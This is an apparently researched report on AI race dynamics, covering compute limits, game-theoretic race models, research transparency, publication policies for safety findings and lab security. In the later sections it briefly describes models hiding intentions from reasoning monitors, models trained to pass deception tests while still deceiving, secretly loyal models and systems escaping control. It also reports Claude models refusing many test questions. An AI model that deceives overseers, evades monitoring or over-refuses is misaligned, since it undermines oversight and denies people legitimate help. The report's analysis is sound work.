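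The problem would be most serious in a long halt. Barnett and Scher say that questions about trends in the computing power frontier systems need, and about the security of algorithmic secrets, must be answered before a halt could work. Even if a halt slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5× a year, after ten years a capability would need only about 1/58 of the computing power it needed at the start (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58). Inspectors who began by watching a few huge data centres would then have to watch many smaller ones. If the most efficient techniques leaked early in the halt, inspectors would have to widen their watch sooner.

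Governments can lower a limit as algorithms improve, but a lower limit affects more companies and universities and is harder to enforce. Governments also need to know how good the best algorithms are. If a technique leaks to a few developers and never becomes public, regulators may keep enforcing a limit that no longer prevents the capability it was meant to prevent.

Limits on computing power would still restrict what developers could do with leaked algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, so a developer held to a low limit might get much less than the full benefit of a stolen technique. Developers also need chips to run a model after training it. A group that trained a dangerous model within the limit might be able to run only a few copies, while a large company could run many thousands.

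## Whether openness slows or speeds the race

Secrecy might make an AI race safer by preserving leads and limiting how many developers reach the frontier. Researchers who have analysed such races disagree about whether it does, partly because they make different assumptions about what developers reveal. A developer can let others see how capable its systems are without explaining how it built them, and openness about capabilities can have the opposite effect to openness about methods.

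### Knowing how far ahead the rivals are

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

c − s

builds its AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Cutting safety therefore makes a team likelier to win, but also makes its victory more dangerous. The teams also feel some degree of enmity, e. At e = 0 they don't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

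How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows any capability, including its own;
- 33% if each team knows only its own capability;
- 42% if every team knows every capability.

In the first case, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so the team does not cut its safety.

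In the last case, both teams know who is ahead and by how much. The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, because a rival that took no precautions would score its full capability. A leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If it is only 0.3 ahead, the risk is 70%.

"Information" in this model means knowing how capable the teams are. A leaked technique would instead raise the follower's capability. If the leak cut a known lead from 0.8 to 0.3, it would raise the risk from 20% to 70%, which illustrates the lead-time argument.

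The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, the three probabilities become 60%, 67% and 67%, so ignorance offers little protection. A leak that brought in new competitors could therefore do more harm than one that showed existing competitors where they stood.

Reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 also lowers the risk with two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries, and warn that secrecy can hinder trust. Sharing a technique could therefore make the race both closer and less hostile, and we can't tell from the model which effect would be larger in practice.

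The result that information is dangerous also depends on the rules of the modelled race, in which each team chooses its safety level once and even the smallest advantage in score decides the winner. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu et al., 2023) suggests that public knowledge of capabilities is probably beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. The paper also cautions against relying heavily on any one model, including its own.

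### Sharing methods

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom later considered what would happen if developers published their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as they could. With the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them would be close to the front. Bostrom argues that this closer race would remove two options that may be important for keeping control of an AI system.

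A large lead gives a developer the option to pause, which matters most if researchers can't design and test part of the control mechanism until the rest of the system is finished. It also lets the developer accept a handicap. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a large lead can use the safe system for a while, but a developer with close rivals may not be able to.

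Bostrom also thought openness might speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers already publish much of their work. He expected this effect to be modest. Overall he favoured partial openness, in which outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

### Hidden progress makes restraint harder

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether two competing firms could restrain themselves without government intervention. In its model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily at a lower speed. A disaster can occur only while at least one firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

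If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, each firm would rather slow down even if the other doesn't, so a race can't last. In between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on how it expects the other to respond. A firm might go slowly because it knows that if it sped up, its rival would notice and start racing too.

This threat works only if the rival notices. Suppose a firm doing safety research advances at half speed, and outsiders learn about a new model six months after its developer builds it. A firm that secretly races for those six months makes six months of full-speed progress, while its rival makes three. When the rival finds out, it is three months behind and cannot catch up, because the firm that cheated is now racing openly. If outsiders learned about new models after one month, cheating would gain a firm only about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh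 show that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing can survive only up to a certain delay. If the danger is low enough, pacing cannot survive however short the delay is.

Information about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams cannot react to anything they learn after making their choice, so they use the information only to judge how much risk they need to take. It is helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can react at any time, which deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect, since real developers revise their plans many times during a race. But it also assumes that firms know exactly how far safety research has progressed, which no real developer knows.

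Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could let outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal progress. The evaluators would only need to reveal how capable the models were, so a developer could keep its training methods secret and still reassure rivals that it was not racing.

### If every laboratory published at once

In the model by Gan, laboratories can also share the methods themselves. With capability written out, the hazard formula is

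hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where F is capability and dF/dt is the speed at which it rises. F starts at 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and reaches 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these two points the takeoff period. As before, the terms in brackets are the danger of using models and the danger of training stronger ones, and safety knowledge, S, reduces both.

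Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. If it spends less, it takes longer to get through the takeoff period, which means more safety knowledge but also longer exposure to dangerous models. Gan combines the two effects in the "value of a month", which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard over the whole period. At racing speed, the extra knowledge removes 10.8% and the longer exposure adds 2.6%, for a net reduction of about 8.3%. (One per cent here means 0.01 of total hazard. A total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.)

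Three laboratories turn down this reduction for two reasons. A laboratory that slows down alone makes only its own AI safer, so it gets only a third of the reduction it would get if all three slowed down, or about 2.75%. And finishing a month earlier is worth just as much to it:

- 0.25%, because it gets its profits sooner;
- 2.5%, because it has a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

To make a laboratory wait, a month of delay by all three would have to be worth more than three times 2.75%. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle:

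racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is

0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. With this κ, a head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

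If one rule sets the same speed for all three laboratories, slowing down no longer lowers any laboratory's chance of winning, and it reduces the danger from all three. The only remaining drawback of delay is that profits arrive later, so the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25%.

Immediate publication by every laboratory has the same effect in the model. Each finding reaches all the laboratories at once, so none can get ahead and the 7.5% disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances the other two, so when a laboratory decides how fast to go, it weighs the danger from all three against the profits from finishing sooner. This lowers the remaining 0.75% to 0.25%.

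| Situation in Gan's model | Hurdle for a month of delay | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or immediate publication by all | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

In the last row, laboratories spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. This is less extreme than it sounds, because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months 0.06% of it would be more than a laboratory's entire computing power at the start. But few governments or companies would accept such a long delay. If a common rule could add at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

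These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then chose κ so that the model would reproduce that share. The 7.5% is therefore an unmeasured figure for how much competition would have to contribute to make laboratories race that fast.

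The benefit is smaller if the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. The racing hurdle is then about 1.7%, and a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5 to 10%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed research share.

The model also holds safety effort fixed at 5% of computing power. Laboratories that shared everything might put more into safety, because capability research would no longer give them an advantage, or less, because each could rely on the others' safety work.

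Gan and Bostrom reach opposite conclusions about openness mainly because they treat computing power differently. Gan assumes that all laboratories have the same amount, so they reach every milestone together once they share their findings. Bostrom assumes that developers still differ in chips and data, so one of them can get ahead even when they all have the same algorithms. Bostrom's assumption fits the evidence better, because computing power explains most of the performance of the best models. Publishing every algorithm might therefore shift much of the competition to chips without ending it.

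### Why theft does not have the same effect

Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal: it is delayed, laboratories keep some research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Theft falls short in the same ways, because thieves take only what they can reach, often long after the victim began using it, and may work for a foreign competitor. They also publish nothing in return.

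With Gan's value of κ, a developer that stays six months ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 44% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. It therefore still has a good reason to race if its findings take six months to leak. If they leak after one month, it wins 35% of the time and gains little from being faster.

Gan does not analyse theft, but the same equations can give a rough idea of how it would change a developer's incentives. Suppose there are three equal laboratories, and everything the first one discovers leaks immediately to the second but not to the third. If the first speeds up by a month, so does the second, and the first improves its odds only against the third. The gain from better odds falls by half, from 2.5% to 1.25%. Together with the 0.25% from earlier profits, a month saved is now worth 1.5% to it. Its research also makes the second laboratory's AI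 more dangerous, so it counts two-thirds of the danger instead of one-third. Its hurdle becomes

1.5% ÷ ⅔ = 2.25%.

The victim would therefore slow down, but the other two would still have a hurdle of 8.25%. In Gan's model, one laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. Even if it slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

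This calculation also assumes that the victim expects to lose each finding immediately. If it expects to keep a finding for a while, it has a reason to hurry. Suppose a developer has found a better training method and wants to spend a month testing the resulting model. The test uses up about 8% of the time in which only that developer can profit from the method if it expects a leak in twelve months, and 25% if it expects one in four. Expected leakage can therefore discourage research while also making developers rush their existing discoveries into use.

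Secret theft could also undermine an agreement to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. But a thief's progress may stay hidden until the thief releases a new AI system, and the victim may not know about the theft. If developers think rivals are stealing from them, they may stop trusting reassuring evidence about those rivals' progress.

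*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, discussed earlier, suggests how people might react. Participants' unsafe choices reflected their opponent's behaviour and a fear of falling behind, as well as their attitudes to risk. Unsafe players put only themselves at risk, though, so developers who feared a shared catastrophe might behave differently.

A known leak could sometimes slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader is more willing to wait for its rival when the gap is small, because it has less to lose by letting the rival catch up. A leak that narrowed the gap could therefore make both firms slow down sooner. But this works only if the danger is high enough to make slowing down worthwhile and the firms can see each other's progress. Current developers compete with several rivals, some of them abroad, and often can't see what those rivals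 are building, so expected leakage seems more likely to speed up development than to slow it.

### The case for research transparency

In July 2026, a few months before Gan's paper, the AI Futures Project proposed something close to Gan's ideal. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is "total research transparency", so that AI projects stop hoarding their secrets. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

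A researcher at METR reviewed the plan on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly speaking, total research transparency would let anyone see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Model weights would stay protected, even from direct access by the researchers working on the model, and customer data would stay private. If one government disliked another's research, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

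The METR researcher had just spent months investigating the risk of losing control of AI at four companies, and describes how secrecy hindered the work. METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk. Its staff could ask about dangers they already suspected, for example whether a model reasoned in a form people couldn't read. They could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of a company's training process, that might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR saw them. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information, and new considerations came up as soon as more experts could join in.

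The researcher also thinks transparency would make rules easier to enforce. For example, many AI companies say they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, but several have reported training on it by accident. If outsiders could see the training code, they could check whether a company was keeping even a vague promise. Researchers at competing companies would make especially good inspectors because they have the expertise and a motive to report violations.

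This is strong evidence that METR had too little access, but weaker evidence that companies should publish everything. Inspectors who could see all the training code under a promise of confidentiality would avoid many of these problems. But they still couldn't discuss their findings freely with outside experts, and nobody else could check their conclusions.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that training human-level AI in secret would increase both the risk of losing control and the risk that a few people would gain too much power.

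### Secrecy and the concentration of power

The METR researcher points out that even a small lead can soon become overwhelming if AI progress keeps accelerating. A company that kept its progress secret might become very powerful before governments or the public knew. It could also give its models secret loyalties, so that they served the company's interests while working for a government or an army. Such loyalties would be much harder to hide if outsiders could inspect how the company trained its models.

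Bostrom agrees that openness would probably make it harder for one developer to monopolize the benefits of AI. If everyone had the same algorithms, influence would depend more on chips. Chips are fairly widely distributed and governments can control them to some extent, so the distribution of power after advanced AI arrives would look more like the distribution before it. In a secretive race, a single company could get far ahead through one lucky discovery.

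But Bostrom also describes a case in which openness would help a small group gain power. If there were already enough chips, and developers needed only one more algorithmic idea to build superintelligence, any group that knew the published research could add the missing idea. Under complete secrecy, a small group would have to make all the earlier discoveries itself.

Spreading AI among many developers does not guarantee that their systems will keep one another in check. Bostrom warns that developers who build on the same published code may produce systems with the same flaw. If that flaw made one system escape human control, the others might fail in the same way.

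### Would transparency hand insights to everyone?

One objection to total research transparency is that it amounts to leaking every insight to every developer, including careless ones. The METR researcher accepts much of this, conceding that companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

Plan A accepts these losses and controls computing power instead. It treats algorithms as inherently hard to contain, and under total transparency the countries in the agreement would not try to contain them. They would regulate chips, slow the search for better algorithms, and try to make most progress come from larger training runs. A developer outside the agreement could read about the latest techniques but would lack the chips to use them at a dangerous scale. If someone inside the agreement started dangerous research,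 the others could see this and object.

The plan is most vulnerable to the discovery of a much more efficient way to train AI. Critics doubt that the plan would stop researchers from looking for one. Its defenders reply that it includes substantial measures to slow algorithmic progress. If researchers found such a method anyway, transparency would immediately spread it to people outside the agreement, who would then need fewer chips. That could help them get around the controls on computing power that the plan relies on to make openness safe.

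Plan A would introduce openness together with an international agreement, inspections and limits on chips. A company that published its best techniques now would help its rivals without gaining any of these protections, so Plan A is not an argument for tolerating leaks today.

The AI Futures Project has also considered less radical options. Under "filtered transparency", developers could redact some information, so the quality of public debate would depend on what they removed. Under "algorithmic security", they would keep their methods secret and continue to train new models, but public discussion of the models' safety would be poorly informed. Or governments could ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power, which would leave little to inspect.

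The METR researcher thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is the most likely outcome and could achieve a lot. If the race models are right, what auditors report would matter as much as how much they see. In September 2026, six companies agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to set up internal safety controls and have outsiders audit them. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. In Gan's model, even if every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would respond by racing faster.

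Auditors could also tell competing developers how quickly each of them was advancing, without revealing any techniques. This would help with the problem that Fudenberg and Koh identified. But if the auditors reported that two developers were almost level, and the two had no agreement to slow down, both might cut their precautions, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

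## When safety findings also advance capabilities

Some findings advance both safety and capabilities, so developers cannot always publish their safety research while keeping their capability research secret. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Researchers who work out what the parts of a model do might use that knowledge to correct dangerous behaviour, or to remove parts that waste computing power. Researchers with such findings have to decide whom to tell, and a few organizations have written rules for that decision.

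### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best-known example. Safety researchers helped develop it to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write down, and it later became part of very successful products. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, for instance, but most people can say which of two answers is more helpful.

Once people have compared pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

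chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model was better behaved and much cheaper to run. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

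Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra research investment would have. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and Habryka attributed most of its success to RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, since the only other capability-focused lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

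Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference. Comparisons between an OpenAI model trained on good examples and a later one trained with RLHF showed real but limited gains. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to try, at a time when few people realized how good language models had become. In his view, people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 anyway.

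He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. In return, researchers could use real systems to test their ideas about how such training fails, and build more ambitious methods from the same components.

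Christiano also argued that holding back useful techniques gains less time than it seems, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so a delay years earlier would be worth less than one at that stage.

Neither man could measure what would have happened without RLHF, and Christiano was judging his own work. Habryka's estimate covers the whole commercial reaction to ChatGPT, while Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his personal share of the acceleration. They mainly disagree about whether OpenAI could have made an equally popular product by training on good examples alone.

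Secrecy might not have helped much in this case. OpenAI and its collaborators published the basic method in 2017, but keeping it from rivals would not have stopped OpenAI from building ChatGPT.

### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network produces its answers. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect whether a model is deceiving people. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways it could also advance capabilities. A finding could directly improve a model or inspire someone else's improvement, or the tools could help developers test changes faster.

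They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But two capability papers had drawn on Anthropic's research into induction heads, which their authors confirmed was a core motivation. An induction head is a small mechanism inside a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that came after it will come next again. If a text has already mentioned "Los Alamos", an induction head helps the model write "Alamos" after the next "Los".

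Concern about a network design called H3 helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post. H3's inventors had tested whether competing designs could do what induction heads do, and built H3 to improve on them where they fell short. In a discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan wrote that H3 should not change anyone's views much in either direction. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts less formal analysis as interpretability too, and credits long study of attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words, with many fundamental improvements. The essay presents these improvements as a success and encourages researchers to look for more, but someone who wanted AI to advance more slowly would consider them harmful.

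Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that better interpretability tools will be more useful for both safety and capabilities. If so, the small effect on capabilities so far may only mean the tools were not yet good enough to matter. They also expect a few findings to account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five harmless results can't assume the next one will be harmless too.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to keep interpretability findings secret. Lucius Bushnaq thought that detecting deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such understanding could lead to massive capability gains. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because interpretability still had far to go and needed many more people. He thought that researchers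 should ask whether a result would directly help a capability researcher, but that trying to trace its indirect effects would paralyse them. Stephen Casper said that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

Nanda's view fits the evidence on most current findings. Bushnaq's concern is about a rare future finding, so most harmless results from today's tools would not be evidence against it.

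Researchers may also want to keep some tests for deception secret, for a reason unrelated to capabilities. If they publish every test, developers might train models to pass them, and those models could still deceive people in ways the tests do not cover.

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a small, trusted group first. A forum for safety researchers reaches more people than such a group, and a major conference reaches many who mainly want to improve capabilities. The drawback of small groups is that newcomers seldom belong to them.

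### Three publication policies

MIRI adopted a much stricter rule in 2018. According to its *2018 Update* (2018), most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organization unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make the AI alignment problem easier to state, and could not predict where those concepts would lead. They might turn out like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that guarantees limits on rounding errors but does not make computers faster, in which case publishing them would be safe. Or they might turn out like probability theory, which, long after its discovery, helped researchers develop machine learning.

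MIRI also hoped secrecy would help its staff think. Researchers reported avoiding ideas that might advance AI capabilities, and said their discussions ranged more widely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared. MIRI thought its early ideas were too confused to help many outsiders anyway, and explaining them took time. It accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to concerns about openness in AI.

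Two years later, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main secret project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, and he did not blame secrecy. MIRI also kept most of its other research undisclosed by default, but it published some, including new mathematical models of agents. From mid-2023 it shifted its focus towards policy and communications, as Barnett and Scher recount.

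We cannot tell from MIRI's experience whether its secrecy policy was a mistake. Outside critics might have noticed a flaw in the theory sooner, but MIRI had often found that readers misunderstood its published papers. Outsiders also cannot judge whether secrecy prevented any harm, because they have not seen the results.

In 2022, Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI safety, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which divides projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while named groups may know about a private one. The rules cover information that could speed up AI progress. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses even a published technique to train networks faster, since this could draw attention to the technique.

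The company explained the need for separate lists with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

With only five people, it would be 77%. At Conjecture, anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the default is to agree. Releasing a private project requires the consent of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

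Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy can reduce productivity. Researchers benefit from asking many colleagues about their work, and most ideas are useful mainly because they help others think. Separate projects may duplicate each other's work. The company hoped that organizations with similar rules would trust one another enough to share more. It published the policy while still trying it out, so these costs and benefits were expected, not measured. It designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies.

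Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish capability research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It publishes much of its safety research, and it regards RLHF as safety research even though the method also has commercial value. Its staff have said that they do not consider any subject automatically safe to publish, and that they weigh the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities.

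This arrangement lets other researchers use many of Anthropic's safety findings, but outsiders cannot fully check a safety claim that depends on unpublished details of how Anthropic trained a model. The company's original reason for secrecy has also become harder to separate from its commercial interests. Anthropic has since released models that it described as advancing the frontier, and these can intensify competition even if the methods behind them stay secret.

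More recently, Anthropic has begun to publish plans and working practices as well as research results. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for its safety work. Anthropic hopes these will inspire other developers to publish goals that it can learn from.

### A test for publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe studied when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Publication does less harm if attackers would soon have found the information anyway or cannot use it. It does more good if defenders can develop a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the company responsible can write a patch and send it to its customers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this may not hold for AI research, since some harmful uses of AI have no quick remedy.

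They were mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, but the same considerations apply here. If a researcher finds a trick that makes a model ignore its safety rules, the developer can try to block it, but no patch can stop competitors from using a more efficient training method.

A researcher could turn these considerations into a rough test by estimating two quantities, in months:

safety gain = safety work saved × share of safety researchers who can use the finding × share of the next year before they would have had it anyway

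capability cost = capability progress brought forward × share of frontier developers who can use the finding × share of the next year before they would have had it anyway

Publishing a finding passes the test if the months of safety work it contributes exceed v times the months by which it speeds up capability progress. Here v is the number of months of safety work needed to make up for one month of faster capability progress.

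Take a hypothetical interpretability team that finds a better way to trace why a model gives deceptive answers. It would save safety researchers two months of work, but only half of them have the necessary access to a model's internals. Nobody else is likely to find it within a year. The safety gain is therefore

2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 month.

The same finding also shows developers how to save 10% of their training compute, which by the earlier calculation is worth about half a month. Four-fifths of frontier developers could use it, but they would have found an equivalent saving within four months. The capability cost is

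0.5 × 0.8 × 4/12 ≈ 0.13 months.

The team should publish unless it thinks a month of faster capability progress does more harm than 7.5 months of safety work can undo.

A small chance of a much larger effect would change this considerably. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone turns the finding into a fourfold saving, worth about six months, that nobody else would have found within the year. The expected loss from advancing capabilities then rises to about 0.37 months, and publication passes only if v is below 2.7. If the team already knew how to get the fourfold saving, the expected loss would be about 4.9 months, and v would have to be below 0.2.

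Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, but the test helps show where people disagree. Christiano thought that RLHF brought capabilities forward very little and that early delays had limited value, so for him both the harm from advancing capabilities and v were low. Habryka thought the harm was much larger. MIRI expected a finding's consequences to remain unclear for years, in which case a researcher could not estimate the harm when publishing.

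### Hidden reasoning text

Developers sometimes withhold material that safety researchers want to study, because competitors could copy from it. For example, people may be able to spot a plan to deceive in the text of a model's reasoning, but the same text makes distillation more effective.

When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it showed customers a model-written summary instead of the full reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Monitoring works best if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, because such training might teach the model to leave bad intentions out of the text. But unedited reasoning may contain things a company does not want to show its customers.

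Anthropic made the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible in February 2025, partly to help researchers. With the Claude 4 models that May, it began summarizing longer reasoning, but developers who needed the full text could ask for access. The leading American companies have since usually shown summaries of their closed models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, shows its reasoning in full, and anyone can download the model.

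Outside researchers lose evidence when they see only a summary of a model's reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether their reasoning mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Outsiders can repeat the experiment on R1 because its full reasoning is visible, but the results may not apply to other companies' models. If they tested a model that shows only a summary, they could not tell whether the model or the summary had left out the hint. The experiment shows that even the full reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer.

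OpenAI's reasons justify hiding the reasoning text from ordinary customers more than from safety researchers. Researchers who promised confidentiality could study it without giving competitors a large collection to copy, and OpenAI would not need to make it presentable. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning for an evaluation in 2025. But such access depends on the developer's consent, so it is of little use to researchers the company has not chosen.

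### Sharing with a few

Selective sharing, of which confidential access is one form, could also work for findings that are too risky to publish. Suppose the team with the fourfold saving told ten safety researchers at other laboratories, who could together achieve 60% of the safety gain, or 0.6 months. If each had a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance of a leak would be about 10%, and the expected capability advance would be just under 0.5 months. At v = 1, sharing with this group would narrowly pass the test that publication would fail badly.

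*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways laboratories could cooperate directly, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and exchanging alignment methods. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts. The exercise revealed differences that each company might have missed by testing alone, without requiring either to disclose how it had trained its models.

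Government institutes have also found flaws that developers could correct. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together, they could have let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI corrected them within one business day. Anthropic reported that it had redesigned some safeguards after American and British government testers found ways around them.

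These cases nearly meet the conditions under which Shevlane and Dafoe expect disclosure to help defenders, because the developer could act on each report and protect its users directly. There is much less public evidence that laboratories share unpublished methods for making models safer. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an agreement on sharing safety information in March 2025. Felstead notes that very little is public about how the agreement works.

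Competition law may discourage such sharing. American companies worry that regulators could treat an exchange of sensitive information, or a joint decision to delay a model, as collusion. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. Official guidelines from 2000, which recognized that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers, also lapsed in 2024. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action can deter companies even if their plans are lawful.

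Sharing would remain commercially difficult even if the law were clearer. A laboratory that learned of a fourfold saving through a safety exchange would have a strong reason to use it, and the laboratory that shared it could not easily check whether the recipient had used it. Selective sharing is therefore easier for tests and security flaws than for findings that would help the recipient build a better model.

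## Protecting insights and what protection costs

A developer that decides to keep a finding secret still has to protect it from spies, criminals and careless staff. The measures that might stop a foreign intelligence service would also slow research, including research on keeping AI under control.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A company decides which insights to protect and from whom, and can then use the framework to estimate what that would take.

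| Level | Attacker | Typical measures | Burden on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Multi-step login, software that detects intrusions | Very small |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted disks, need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
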